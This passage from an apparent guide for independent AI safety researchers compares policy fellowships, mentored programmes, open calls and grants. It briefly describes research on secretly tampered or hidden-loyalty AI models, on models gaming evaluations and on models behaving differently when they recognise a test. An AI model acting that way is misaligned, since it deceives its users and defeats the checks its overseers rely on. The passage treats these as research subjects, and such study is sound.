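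Someone without the right to work in the US or the UK can take part from home if IAPS can hire in their country. It can hire in many countries, though not all, and invites applicants to ask about theirs. Remote fellows must still travel to Washington for the first two weeks. IAPS writes an invitation letter, but fellows must get their own visa. It plans to finish selection by early December, which leaves about eleven weeks to get one. In exceptional circumstances, a fellow can start a few weeks late and miss some or all of the Washington programme. IAPS does not say whether a delayed visa would count, so anyone likely to face a long wait should ask before applying.

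### Selection and the two tracks

Applications for spring 2027 have closed, and IAPS expected to reply to candidates by mid-October. Those who pass the first stage complete a written task and a short recorded interview. IAPS holds live interviews with the finalists in November.

IAPS looks mainly for good judgement and an aptitude for understanding the implications of AI. Candidates don't need technical expertise or policy experience, although government experience helps. They need to show they understand the subjects IAPS works on, which for this round include chip export controls, verification technology and AI-enabled cyberattacks.

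Applicants can choose the Research Track, the Applied Track or both. On the Research Track, a fellow and a supervisor define a question in the first few weeks, and the fellow then does most of the analysis and writing, aiming for a publishable report. The fellow has some freedom within the supervisor's subject, particularly if they arrive with a specific question in mind.

The Applied Track suits people who want to do practical policy work. Past fellows have run workshops, helped assess grant applications and worked on policy memos. Yvette Bourcicot, a former senior US Army official, worked with The Future Society on implementing state AI safety laws. She also convened senior officials and experts to develop ways to verify how others use AI. Research and writing skills matter less for these placements. The Research Track better suits a researcher who needs a publication.

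The odds are about as low as GovAI's. IAPS (2025) reports in its review of the year that it selected 29 fellows from more than 5,600 applicants, or about 0.5 per cent. If the same number applied for 45 places, the rate would be 0.8 per cent, but applications may rise too, as they did at GovAI.

Successful applicants vary widely in seniority. The 28 fellows IAPS lists for 2026 include a second-year undergraduate and a former assistant director-general of UNESCO, and ten are Senior Fellows. Most are employed or studying, though about six list no current employer or course in their biographies. IAPS admits people who have worked independently, but they often have institutional experience as well. Lara Thurnherr, a 2025 fellow, had done independent research on how AI could concentrate power, but she had also been a visiting fellow at GovAI and worked for several policy organisations.

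### Sumaya Nur Adan and the network of AI safety institutes

Sumaya Nur Adan, a fellow in the first cohort in 2024, studied the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which brings together government bodies that work on the safety of advanced AI. Governments agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to create the network, and its ten initial members were due to meet in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November. The fellowship ended on 11 October, according to Net Impact's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) AI Policy Fellowship*. The project therefore had a clear audience and an unusually firm deadline.

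Adan and two IAPS researchers wrote a commentary for the meeting. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) discusses what the network should work on, who should belong to it and how members should cooperate. It recommends that the network concentrate on standards, information sharing and evaluations.

They also proposed three classes of membership. Countries with established institutes would be core members with voting rights. Countries at an earlier stage would be associate members, which could join working groups but not vote. Companies, universities and other organisations could take part in selected projects as observers. This would allow some cooperation with China even if the United States opposed its full membership, since the Chinese government could become an associate or particular Chinese institutions could become observers.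 The authors advised against giving the whole network access to unreleased models, partly because sensitive technical information might reach countries with weaker security.

The commentary contains information an outsider would have struggled to find. Adan and colleagues used IAPS research on Chinese institutions that might work with foreign safety institutes. They also referred to an upcoming brief by The Future Society and adapted a table from a forthcoming paper by Thurnherr, who became an IAPS fellow the following year. Someone working alone in October 2024 might not have known that either unpublished piece existed.

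IAPS does not report that the network adopted the proposed membership rules, but the project did lead to more work. After the fellowship, IAPS planned to keep working with Adan on a platform that the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, had commissioned to help governments share knowledge about AI safety. She also planned to continue her research with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. She later co-founded the Center for AI Security and Access and went on to study for a doctorate in computer science at Oxford. She was already an adviser to the British government, so the fellowship was only one of several reasons for these opportunities.

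### Dave Banerjee and AI integrity

Dave Banerjee came to IAPS in 2025 with a background closer to that of many AI safety researchers. He had studied the cost of hacking an Nvidia H100 AI chip in a short project with the mentoring programme SPAR. He had also completed ARENA, a five-week technical course on AI alignment, and worked on computing power as a summer fellow at GovAI.

His report for IAPS, *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), was about the security of AI models. It defines integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised changes that could affect how an AI system behaves. Such a change could, for example, make a model serve an attacker's interests without its users knowing. His co-author, Onni Aarne, leads IAPS's research on compute policy and has worked on chip location checks. Aarne was a mentor for the 2026 cohort.

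Banerjee and Aarne made four recommendations to the US government:

- Organise exercises in which intelligence agencies test the security of AI companies' infrastructure and private specialists try to tamper with models.
- Write voluntary security standards for AI developers through the National Institute of Standards and Technology.
- Create a centre where AI developers and national security agencies can exchange information about threats.
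- Appoint three programme managers at government research agencies to fund work on detecting tampered models, securing infrastructure and controlling AI systems that might be compromised.

Some of these proposals build on existing plans. The White House had already called for an information-sharing centre for critical infrastructure sectors that use AI, and Banerjee and Aarne proposed including the companies that develop the most advanced models. They also proposed adding integrity protections to emerging standards on model theft, since separate standards could confuse companies. An official working on either plan would have had a specific change to consider. Someone without a supervisor in policy could easily have written a good technical report and left out the links to existing plans.

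In their acknowledgements, the authors thank Ashwin Acharya for encouraging them to begin research in this area, so the subject came at least partly from someone else. However, Banerjee's stated interests include preventing AI from centralising power, and a model secretly loyal to one person or group could help centralise it. He may have kept much of his own research agenda while writing for officials concerned with national security.

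Banerjee later joined IAPS as a researcher. The Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, has since used the report's classification of hidden objectives in a discussion of government AI. This is evidence that people outside IAPS have read the report, but not that any agency has followed its recommendations.

The report cites a paper from February 2026, so Banerjee was still working on the report the year after he became a fellow. IAPS reports that more than half of the most recent cohort extended their three-month fellowship by 4 to 12 weeks. The longest extensions doubled its length. Some fellows may have needed to finish a report, while others may have been waiting for their next job. Fellows apply for an extension during the programme, so an unaffiliated researcher can't count on the extra time when planning a project or a budget.

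### A ready reader or one's own question

A fellow who joins a workstream has at least one reader who already wants the result. The Future Society supervised three members of the 2024 cohort and then hired all three. Two had worked on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the other had led a public consultation before the Paris AI summit. The Future Society's staff had seen them do work it needed, which is better evidence for an employer than a paper on an unrelated subject.

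A supervisor may also have contacts in government that an outsider lacks. IAPS reports that two US bills drew on its research. The Chip Security Act used its work on location verification, and the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act used its proposal for a whistleblower programme at the agency that enforces export controls. This is IAPS's own account of its influence, and it does not credit fellows with these results. Still, a fellow working on chip smuggling with one of the researchers behind this work would be much more likely than an outsider to learn what legislators wanted to know.

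The fellow may have to give up a preferred subject in return. Severin Field, a 2026 fellow, had written a master's thesis on interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. He listed backdoors, data poisoning and export controls as policy interests in his biography. At IAPS he contributed to a report on democratic oversight of AI and published a blog post on AI researchers' views of self-improving AI. He may have welcomed the change, but his case shows that a placement can fall outside a fellow's existing interests.

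A stronger objection than personal preference is that institutions may all neglect the same important question, and an outsider who joins an existing workstream would then stop working on something nobody else will study. This is a real loss when the researcher has good evidence that the question matters. But a supervisor can help the fellow tell a neglected question from one that officials have already settled, and the fellow can return to the original question after three months.

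For most unaffiliated researchers with few policy contacts, joining a workstream is probably worth the loss of freedom. People with a half-finished study, or a subject far from IAPS's priorities, would do better to seek a fellowship that lets them choose the project. Others can look for a question that fits a mentor's work. Mauricio Baker, who co-wrote *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* as an independent researcher, was at RAND and Oxford by the time he mentored the 2026 cohort on verification. A safety researcher with a method for detecting unauthorised training runs could suggest testing whether it would work under an international agreement. Aarne is setting up a new workstream on institutional resilience, which may have more room for a fellow's own question than an established programme.

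## Short mentored projects: MIRI, SPAR, AI Safety Camp and Apart

Fellows at GovAI and IAPS usually work full-time for three months, and most spend at least part of that time in London or Washington. Unaffiliated researchers with another job or a family to look after often can't do this, but they may be able to join a shorter or part-time project from home. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), SPAR, AI Safety Camp and Apart Research all run such programmes, although MIRI's requires two months of full-time work.

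| Programme | Length | Hours | Place | Pay | Who proposes the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI Technical Governance Team fellowship | 8 weeks | 40 a week | Remote, with a first week in Berkeley, California | $1,200 a week | MIRI or the fellow |
| SPAR | 3 months | 5–20 a week | Remote | Unpaid | The mentor |
| AI Safety Camp | 3 months | At least 10 a week | Remote | Unpaid in 2026 | A participant who leads the project |
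| Apart Research sprint | A weekend | Most of the weekend | Online, sometimes with local venues | Prizes for the best entries | The team, within a set theme |

Pivotal Research runs a nine-week, full-time fellowship in London, with 129 alumni from seven cohorts, or about 18 per cohort. At 40 hours a week, each fellow works 360 hours. An AI Safety Camp participant who works ten hours a week for three months puts in about 130, and a SPAR mentee who works the minimum of five hours a week puts in about 65. Those part-time hours are enough for a literature review or a small experiment, but rarely for a study that needs new data and several rounds of revision.

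### MIRI's technical governance fellowship

*Announcing* (Brewer and Barnett, December 2025) describes a small fellowship that MIRI's Technical Governance Team planned for 2026. Fellows spend the first week choosing a project from the team's list or designing one that fits its research agenda. They then work on the project for seven weeks with the team's guidance. MIRI pays for flights and housing for the opening week in Berkeley, and fellows who live nearby can use its office throughout.

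The stipend is $1,200 a week, or $9,600 in total. IAPS pays remote fellows $1,500 a week, but its fellowship is a month longer. MIRI planned to set the dates between February and August 2026 based on when applicants were free, which could suit a teacher or a student with a long summer break. MIRI doesn't sponsor visas, so anyone who needs one to enter the United States should ask whether they can join the first week online. Applications have closed, but people can register their interest in future cohorts.

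Many of the example projects concern an international agreement to halt or limit AI development. In one, the fellow would study how inspectors could tell whether a data centre's chips were training an AI model or doing other intensive work. The fellow would look for hardware signals, such as patterns of power use, that reveal training even when the owner tries to hide it.

Another project would limit the size of AI clusters by restricting communication between groups of chips. Developers train the largest models on many chips, which must exchange their results frequently. If two groups of chips are training a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and exchange two bytes per parameter after each training step, they have to send two terabytes each time. Over a link limited to one gigabyte per second, this takes 2,000 seconds, or more than half an hour, and training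 requires many thousands of steps. But developers could compress the data or exchange it less often, so a fellow would need to work out how strict the limit should be and which workarounds it would stop.

Other projects need legal or historical knowledge. For example, a fellow could examine the US President's powers to stop AI development, or study which measures helped countries that distrusted each other cooperate on arms control. MIRI looks for people with research or policy experience who can work independently for long periods, which should help applicants used to working alone. It also wants fellows who care deeply about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). Someone who thinks halting AI development is unwise would probably find few suitable projects.

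Brewer and Barnett say one of the fellowship's main goals is to find full-time staff. It is therefore a long paid trial for someone who wants to work at MIRI. MIRI has not published the number of applicants or places, so candidates can't estimate their chances.

The application takes 45 to 60 minutes. In the discussion below MIRI's *Announcing*, one reader objected that people who value their time won't spend an hour on an application with a low chance of success, and suggested a first stage asking only for basic details, a CV and links to earlier work. The organisers replied that they had shortened the form but often relied on written answers even for initial screening. The objection is reasonable, especially for people applying to many programmes, but a first stage based on CVs would probably favour applicants with well-known employers. Written answers let unaffiliated researchers show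 how they think.

### SPAR: part-time work under a mentor

The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) matches newcomers with experienced researchers for three months. Like IAPS, it generally places people in projects that a mentor has already proposed, but participants can keep their jobs. SPAR offered more than 130 projects in its spring 2026 round, which ran from 16 February to 16 May. The mentors included people from RAND, MIRI and AISI. The programme is open to undergraduates, graduate students and professionals, and many successful mentees had no prior research experience.

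Applicants choose from a list of projects, and mentors review applications as they arrive. Popular projects fill quickly, so it helps to apply well before the deadline. Some projects require particular skills, but SPAR encourages people to apply even if they don't meet every criterion. Applicants can be more specific than they could be when applying to a general fellowship, because they already know the research question and can explain how they would begin.

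The number of governance projects has grown. For the autumn 2025 round, SPAR advertised more than 80 projects, over 30 of them on policy, and expected to accept more than 200 mentees, or about 2.5 per project. At that ratio, the spring 2026 round would have had room for about 325 people. SPAR did not give the number of applicants in either announcement, so the acceptance rate is unknown.

SPAR's *Mentor*, a 2025 advertisement, describes the programme as voluntary, so applicants should not expect a stipend. It asks mentors for two to ten hours a week. A mentor who gives two hours a week to a team of three has about 40 minutes for each person if they meet separately. Before accepting a place, an applicant should ask how often they will meet the mentor and who will comment on drafts.

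Mentees must write a midterm and a final report, which gives them something to show an employer even if the project never becomes a paper. According to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, the round ends with a Demo Day that AI safety organisations attend, and some projects can be extended. Dave Banerjee did a SPAR project on the cost of hacking an AI chip before his fellowship at IAPS, where he wrote about the security of AI models. SPAR was not his only training before the fellowship, but the project gave him experience close to his later policy work.

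A mentor's employer has no obligation to use a project's results. A mentee who works with someone from AISI gets that person's advice and perhaps a reference, but should not describe the project as work for the British government.

### AI Safety Camp: proposing a project and recruiting a team

AI Safety Camp gives participants more control because some of them propose the projects and lead the teams. Its eleventh edition ran online from January to April 2026. Prospective project leads had to submit a proposal by 28 September 2025, and the organisers guaranteed at least one call to everyone who met this deadline. Applicants could then revise their plans until 19 October, and the organisers judged the revised versions.

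Leads of research projects need some experience. A year of a doctorate, a previous AI safety research programme or an internship at an AI safety organisation is enough, and other research experience may count. Leads of campaigning projects must have overseen similar work or have a solid plan to recruit people who have. A project idea doesn't need to be original if the lead understands it well and credits its source.

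At AI Safety Camp, the lead of each accepted project reviews applications and chooses the team. Prospective team members could apply until 23 November 2025, and those without a favourite project could send one general application for all of them. The eleventh edition had 27 public projects, according to AI Safety Camp's *11th edition*, and the organisers expected everyone to work ten hours a week and join weekly meetings.

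Leading a team lets an unaffiliated researcher with a good question pursue that question, gain several collaborators and learn to manage research. But the lead gets less supervision than a SPAR mentee. Organisers and former leads comment on the plan, and then the lead has to guide the work. A researcher who is unsure how to design a study is better off joining someone else's project first.

AI Safety Camp is unusually open to different views. The organisers sometimes accept proposals they don't consider a priority, provided the reasoning is plausible and the project lead responds to feedback. Acceptance is therefore weak evidence that a project's question matters to governments. The tenth edition included legal research and campaigns to slow AI development, and one team worked on expanding the campaign group PauseAI. Someone who hopes to advise officials may prefer a project with a narrower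 policy question.

Competition for places at AI Safety Camp has increased. The tenth edition, held in early 2025, received 405 applications for 32 projects. Applications had risen by 65 per cent since the previous edition, but projects by only 19 per cent. The organisers estimated that 40 projects would involve more than 150 people, or about four per project. At that team size, the tenth edition would have had about 120 participants, including the 32 leads. The acceptance rate would then be roughly 22 to 30 per cent, depending on whether the 405 applications included those from leads. Even so, a researcher is far more likely to get a place there than at GovAI or IAPS, where about one applicant in 200 succeeds.

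The main reason for the lack of pay is that the camp has little money. The organisers wanted $300,000 for the eleventh edition, enough for 40 projects and stipends of $1,500 for each lead and $1,000 for each team member. They raised $45,115, according to Ellen's fundraising page, *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*. They had calculated that $40,000 would pay for 25 projects without stipends, which is close to what they ran. Even if a late grant had arrived, only participants in low-income countries would have received stipends. For the twelfth edition, AI Safety Camp set a basic budget of $126,000, including up to $1,000 per project for software and computing.

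### Apart Research's weekend sprints

Apart Research organises weekend research sprints, also called hackathons. Apart sets a theme, and participants form teams, choose a question within it, and submit a short report at the end. Judges give prizes to the best entries, and Apart helps some teams develop their work further. Participants don't need to be employed or to move, though a team usually learns more if at least one member can program.

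A weekend sprint is too short to check a new method thoroughly or find out what officials need, but someone can use it to learn whether they enjoy the work before they commit three months to it. A team might build a simple test of whether AI agents follow a company's stated safety rules, then find that the rules are too vague to test. A team member could turn that result into a proposal for AI Safety Camp, working with a teammate who has already shown that they can finish something.

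### From AI Safety Camp to European standards

The AI Standards Lab began in March 2023 as a part-time governance pilot at AI Safety Camp, led by Koen Holtman, and continued after the programme ended. European legislators were then working on the EU AI Act, which sets broad legal requirements for AI and leaves many technical details to standards. A company that follows an approved standard can more easily show that it complies with the law, so the wording of these standards can matter a lot.

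Standards bodies were writing the documents in a committee called CEN-CENELEC JTC21. The AI Standards Lab planned to read the AI safety literature and rewrite the relevant findings in the language of standards. By the start of 2024, the Lab, which had started with volunteers, was advertising for two or three full-time research analysts at $25 to $35 an hour, for eight to twelve months. Applicants didn't have to live in the EU.

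It could do this because funders supported it. Good Ventures, a foundation, records a $200,000 grant to the Lab on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. AI Safety Camp lists a grant of the same amount from Open Philanthropy to *Policy Proposals for High-Risk AI*, a project from the camp's eighth edition that is very probably the Lab under its earlier name. That project received $594,000 from four sources.

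The Lab published its main paper in October 2024, about nineteen months after the pilot began. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) lists risks from general-purpose AI and ways to manage them. Each entry has a label, a title and a short description. One entry describes how developers can document the collection and labelling of their training data, including ways people might misuse the data, but doesn't recommend a particular rule.

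Several features of the catalogue would help a standards committee. All of it is in the public domain, so anyone can copy or change the text without giving credit. It describes each measure but leaves regulators to decide when a company should have to use it. It also mostly avoids repeating measures from existing international standards. If the same information were in a conventional academic paper, a committee member would have to rewrite it and check the copyright.

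Gipiškis and colleagues labelled some measures as experimental. This matters to safety researchers because the European Commission's definition of the state of the art requires acceptance as good practice and doesn't necessarily include experimental research. A researcher with a new method for detecting deception in AI models therefore shouldn't expect a standard to require it soon. They could still help by documenting the risk the method addresses, since Gipiškis and colleagues treat knowledge of the risks as already part of the state of the art.

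Holtman has become a recognised source on the subject. In June 2025, he and Tekla Emborg of the Future of Life Institute updated *Standard Setting*, a public guide to the EU process (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2023). Ariel Gil, a co-founder of the Lab, describes it on his website as a key contributor to the final EU code of practice for general-purpose AI and puts its funding at more than $1 million. He is well placed to know, but he has an interest in the Lab's reputation and doesn't identify any passages that it wrote. The public-domain licence makes the claim harder to check, because a drafter could have copied a paragraph without mentioning the Lab, which is what the authors wanted.

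In January 2025, Gil estimated that without the camp he would have found full-time work in the field at least a year later, and that the EU standards would have been much weaker. He wrote this to support the camp's fundraising, so his account is probably favourable. He has since moved to an advisory role at the Lab and become a technical research manager at Pivotal, another programme that trains newcomers.

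### What is known about alumni

AI Safety Camp has published a list of results from its first seven years. By early 2025, its alumni had taken 43 jobs in AI safety, including two at GovAI and one at The Future Society in governance, and founded ten organisations. The organisers counted the positions they knew about rather than surveying alumni, so some jobs are probably missing. They also don't give the total number of alumni. GovAI, by contrast, reports the share of its alumni who are in longer-term governance roles after a year, which applicants can at least compare with another programme's figure.

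The organisers don't regard every job on the list as a success. They consider positions at OpenAI harmful overall and have serious concerns about jobs at other companies trying to build highly capable AI. Someone with a different view of these companies would judge the results differently.

Eleven listed projects that began at the camp had received about $1.4 million in later grants, about 83 per cent of which went to three of them. The largest share went to the high-risk AI policy project that seems to have become the Lab. Another $305,000 went to research on whether people can control highly capable AI, led by Remmelt Ellen, one of the camp's organisers, and the philosopher Anders Sandberg. An experienced organiser's success in raising money is a poor guide to what a newcomer can expect. Most camp projects received no grant on the list, and several of the eleven got $10,000 or less.

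The tenth edition had more modest results, which may be closer to a typical experience. AI Safety Camp reports that its projects led to published papers, resources for other researchers and grants for further work, and helped some participants move into full-time jobs. Finishing a paper with three colleagues is useful, but participants can't count on income from a grant or a job afterwards.

### More trainees than posts

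Some people in the field object that these programmes train more researchers than institutions can employ. If SPAR's policy projects had the same number of places as its other projects, they alone would have had about 75 mentees in autumn 2025. GovAI's research team grew by six people that year. About a dozen institutions would each have had to add six researchers to employ all the policy mentees from that round. Many mentees are students or already have jobs, so they may not all want such a post. But SPAR runs more than one round a year, and people from Pivotal, GovAI, IAPS and AI Safety Camp apply for the same jobs.

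AI Safety Camp's organisers accept much of this objection. In their fundraising appeal for the eleventh edition, they acknowledged that many programmes now train newcomers and that the main shortages had shifted to salary funding and the management of organisations. But they gave two reasons to continue. One is that governments and other institutions are becoming more concerned about AI and could create many more posts. If the camp had closed by then, someone would have to rebuild it, which the organisers expect to cost more than keeping it open.

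The recent growth of GovAI and IAPS gives this argument some support, although most of the places they have added are temporary. Keeping trained people available also mainly benefits future employers, while participants give their time now without pay, so the organisers' reasoning supports funding the camp more than it supports joining it.

Their other reason is that the camp helps people start organisations, which can then employ others. The AI Standards Lab is strong evidence that this can happen, since it was hiring within a year of its pilot. But the lab depended on an experienced lead, a law that was about to create demand for standards, and several large grants. Few projects will have all of these, and training more people will not by itself produce more funders.

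The risk to a participant depends on what they give up. Someone who works ten hours a week on a SPAR project while keeping a regular job loses some evenings if it doesn't lead to a new job. Someone who leaves a secure job risks much more. Erik Leklem, a US government official with experience in national security and AI governance, commented on the fundraising page for AI Safety Camp's twelfth edition that the camp had encouraged him to move into AI safety full-time. He may do valuable work there, but he would be leaving a government career that many people in the field are trying to enter.

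It makes sense for an unaffiliated researcher to choose a project worth finishing even if it doesn't lead to a job offer. A report on detecting AI training could become a comment to a government agency, part of a grant proposal or a work sample for GovAI. An unpaid literature review on a subject the researcher doesn't intend to pursue is harder to justify, unless they particularly want to work with the mentor.

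## The Institute for Progress and open calls for policy proposals

Some institutions publish policy proposals by people they don't employ. The outsider supplies an idea and usually a draft. The institution edits the draft, publishes it under its own name with credit to the author, and sends it to people who could act on it. Such a document, often called a policy memo, describes one problem and recommends what a particular official or funder should do about it.

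The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, has an open call for policy proposals for *The Launch Sequence*, its collection of projects to prepare the world for advanced AI. IFP also works on science funding, immigration, biotechnology and infrastructure. Foundations pay for most of this work, and IFP refuses donations from corporations and foreign governments, according to its *Team* page.

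### From a short pitch to a published plan

The Institute for Progress (IFP) opened its Launch Sequence call for proposals on 23 January 2026 and was still accepting pitches in September. It asks for 200 to 400 words on a project that would accelerate science, strengthen security or help institutions adapt to advanced AI. There is no deadline, and applicants may send several pitches. IFP doesn't ask for a degree, an employer or residence in the United States, and the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Request for Proposals, The Launch Sequence* lists the work as remote.

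Most topics for AI safety researchers are listed under security. For example, IFP suggests a method for data-centre operators to prove that their chips run only models that have passed a given evaluation, without revealing the models or their data. It also suggests ways to stop people or models from gaming evaluations, and AI agents that monitor an untrusted model for signs of compromise. Researchers with a legal background could propose rules on who is responsible for an AI agent's decisions.

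In a pitch, applicants must explain why the problem matters and why companies won't solve it quickly enough without help. AI must be an important part of the problem or the solution, though IFP interprets this broadly. Better protective equipment for pandemics qualifies, for example, because AI may make it easier to create dangerous viruses. Applicants must also describe a specific solution and how to build it, so a researcher who has found a flaw in AI evaluations needs to know who should fix it before applying.

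IFP aims to reply to pitches within a few weeks. It invites people who send promising ones to write a detailed outline, then works with the best of them on a plan of under 2,000 words. Its staff help with research, writing and editing, and outside experts comment on the plan. IFP expects the process to take 8 to 14 weeks from accepted pitch to publication.

Authors receive $10,000 when IFP publishes their plan. For someone working full-time, that would be about $710 to $1,250 a week, compared with $1,200 a week on MIRI's fellowship. Many authors could presumably do the work part-time. But IFP doesn't promise to pay for an outline or draft it decides not to publish, so the honorarium is a poor substitute for a fellowship stipend if the author needs a reliable income.

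People with an idea but no time to develop it can apply as "idea scouts". If IFP publishes another author's plan based on the idea, the scout gets credit and $1,000. IFP decides whether it had already considered the idea, and it pays only one scout per plan. IFP also pays $1,000 to anyone who refers a successful author.

After publication, IFP introduces authors to funders, possible co-founders and policymakers. It claims no rights to the idea and no share in any resulting company. It also had the 2025 proposals bound into a book for all 535 offices in Congress, a mailing that would be expensive for someone working alone.

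### Who has written for the collection

By September 2026, *The Launch Sequence* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), contained 17 projects. IFP had invited people to write the first 16, which appeared in August and September 2025, so those projects show what it likes to publish but not how it treats uninvited proposals. It had added only one project since opening its call for proposals, and none in the new category of adapting institutions.

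IFP has not published how many authors had no institutional affiliation. It names eight who were still working on their proposed solutions in January 2026, all of them at organisations, including RAND, OpenMined and the US defence research agency DARPA. Affiliated authors are probably overrepresented in this group, since an employer's support makes it easier to continue a project. IFP's team page has listed Miles Brundage, another of the 2025 authors, as an independent researcher. But he was also a non-resident senior fellow at IFP and had previously worked on policy at OpenAI, so his case is weak evidence of an unknown researcher's chances.

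The project that IFP added after opening the call had an even stronger start. Institute for Progress' *The Deliverome Project* (2026) proposes a public database of proteins on the surface of human cells, which drug developers could use to direct medicines to the right tissue. Its authors include Becca Carlson and Bobby Hollingsworth, who founded the nonprofit Deliverome Bio to build the database. On the day IFP published the plan, Pferdehirt's *Radial Supports The Deliverome Project* (2026) announced $5 million in seed funding from Radial, the life sciences division of the Astera Institute. That would pay for half of the first phase, which the authors expect to cost $10 million over two years.

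IFP had listed better drug delivery among the ideas it wanted, but it doesn't say whether the project began as an unsolicited pitch. It also hasn't published how many pitches it receives, so applicants can't estimate their chances. A pitch is worth sending if the research already exists, because it then takes little time to write. People who want to join a project but have no idea of their own can register in IFP's talent database.

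### What *The Great Refactor* asks for

*The Great Refactor*, one of the proposals from August 2025, shows how much detail IFP expects. In it, Bradley and Sastry propose using AI to rewrite widely used software so that attackers can no longer exploit a common kind of programming error.

Programs written in C and C++ control memory directly, so a mistake can let an attacker read or change data. In the Heartbleed attack, which became public in 2014, an attacker sent a server a short message and claimed that it was much longer. The server returned the message along with whatever was next to it in memory, which could include passwords or secret keys. The error affected at least half a million servers, and the cleanup cost an estimated $500 million or more. Only five core developers maintained the software at the time.

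Another language, Rust, prevents most of these errors by checking how a program uses memory before it can run. Translating old software into Rust used to take too much expert labour, but Bradley and Sastry argue that AI has made it affordable. Companies have a reason to protect their own code, but much less reason to pay to protect free software that everyone shares.

The proposal calls for a temporary nonprofit to do the work and specifies which government bodies should help and how, so officials can tell which part of the plan is theirs. DARPA, the National Science Foundation or a new joint programme would provide $50–75 million over five years. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, would help revise procurement guidelines to favour safer software.

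The budget is equally specific:

| Item | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| 43 staff, including benefits and taxes | $69.9 million |
| Grants to people who maintain open-source software | $10 million |
| Rent, insurance, travel and other administration | $8.25 million |
| AI services | $5 million |
| Outside security testing and rewards for finding bugs | $5 million |
| Total | $98.15 million |

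The nonprofit would aim to secure 100 million lines of code at about a dollar a line. In the summary, the request to the US government is for the full $100 million, but in the recommendations it is for $50–75 million, with industry expected to contribute 30 to 40 per cent. The lower request fits the budget. IFP edited the proposal, but an official who read only the summary would still get the wrong figure.

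The estimate of the benefits is weaker than the budget. Bradley and Sastry expect savings of about $2 billion. They assume that attackers exploit 0.5 per cent of vulnerabilities, at a cost of $4.8 million each time, which makes the expected loss $24,000 per vulnerability. Fixing one costs another $3,000, and 70 per cent of vulnerabilities involve memory. To save $2 billion, the code would need to contain about 106,000 vulnerabilities in total (0.7 × $27,000 × 106,000). That is roughly one for every thousand lines, an assumption that Bradley and Sastry don't state. With a tenth as many, the savings would be about $200 million, still twice the cost of the project.

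The nonprofit's first task would be to choose which software to translate. Bradley and Sastry recommend programs that many others depend on, have few maintainers, and already have enough tests to check a translation. They also warn that attackers would turn to other methods, that some organisations would never install the new versions, and that a translation could pass every test and still behave differently from the original. Discussing these problems makes the proposal more useful to an official, who would otherwise have to find them alone.

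The Institute for Progress (IFP) reports that Bradley received grants from IFP and other philanthropic funders to explore founding the nonprofit. It doesn't report any money from DARPA or the National Science Foundation, the agencies the proposal names. Bradley was an experienced researcher by then, having worked at the research groups EleutherAI and CarperAI and published at several leading machine learning conferences.

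IFP claims that some of the other proposals have had more influence on government. It says that one by Caleb Watney inspired a billion-dollar National Science Foundation programme and a bipartisan bill, and that a bill based on another, about automatically repeating scientific studies, was being drafted in January 2026. Watney co-founded IFP, so his success is not good evidence of what an outsider could achieve.

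### Memos at the Federation of American Scientists

IFP had worked with outside authors before. In January 2022, the Federation of American Scientists (2022) described a seven-week programme that its Day One Project had run with IFP, which was then new. Eighteen contributors developed proposals, got comments from experienced policymakers and published memos on subjects such as research funding and US competitiveness. Unlike a rolling call, a group programme like this gives authors a fixed schedule and colleagues at the same stage. But the programme ran several years ago, so before drafting a memo for the Federation, prospective authors should ask whether it is taking outside authors.

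### General research and specific proposals

Some advocates of AI regulation think the field produces too much general research and does too little to turn it into law. A paper that classifies AI risks can't change a company's behaviour by itself. Someone has to use it to devise a policy, someone has to draft the text, an advocate has to persuade legislators, and the legislators have to pass it. If each of these four steps had a 30 per cent chance of success, the paper would lead to a law less than 1 per cent of the time, while a finished draft, which needs only the last two steps, would succeed 9 per cent of the time. The real probabilities are unknown, but each extra step makes success less likely.

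These advocates also object to how the field divides its staff between research and advocacy. Research can make advocates more persuasive, so its value depends partly on how many advocates there are to use it. Most legislators don't have time to turn a list of considerations into a bill. If researchers greatly outnumber advocates, another paper may help very few people, while another advocate could present ideas that nobody has yet taken to a legislator.

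Writing a specific proposal can also reveal mistakes. A researcher might suggest in a general paper that the government should enforce safety tests, without naming an agency to do it. If the researcher then drafts a bill that gives this job to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, officials there will point out that it isn't a regulator, and the researcher will have to find another agency or propose a new one.

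Specific proposals depend on general research. Bradley and Sastry took the 70 per cent figure from earlier work on software vulnerabilities. They also cited Android, where memory errors fell from 76 to 24 per cent of vulnerabilities over six years. The kind of nonprofit they proposed, a focused research organisation, also came from earlier work. By 2022, Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques had written for the Day One Project about creating such organisations. Deliverome Bio has since adopted the same model for a different purpose.

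In a similar example from AI governance, RAND researchers defined a series of security levels for AI companies, each based on how capable an attacker it should stop. One of IFP's 2025 proposals calls for a rapid effort to reach level five, which is meant to protect AI models from the most capable governments. Without RAND's levels, the proposal would have had to define that goal before suggesting how to reach it.

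This reply shows that some general research is necessary, but not that the field needs more of every kind. Marblestone and Rodriques described a type of organisation that others could set up, and the RAND levels gave companies and officials a target. A review that ends with a list of considerations is much harder to use. The advocates' objection is strong against research with no likely user, but weaker when the research supplies a missing fact. For example, a study of how many vulnerabilities old software contains would not recommend a policy, but it could confirm or undermine the $2 billion estimate in *The Great Refactor*.

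Unaffiliated researchers have more reason than most to make specific proposals, because few officials will look for an unknown author's paper and work out what it means for them. For example, if a safety researcher finds that AI models behave differently when they recognise a test, the researcher could propose that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation check for this before relying on a test result. The proposal could estimate the staff time required and name the first test to examine. If the researcher can't yet estimate the time or choose the test, working that out would be a sensible next project.

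## The UK AI Security Institute: research grants and who may hold them

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million for research outside the institute, much more than the $10,000 the Institute for Progress pays authors for a finished plan. Unaffiliated researchers could propose projects to AISI's largest scheme, the Alignment Project, but AISI expected an organisation to receive the money.

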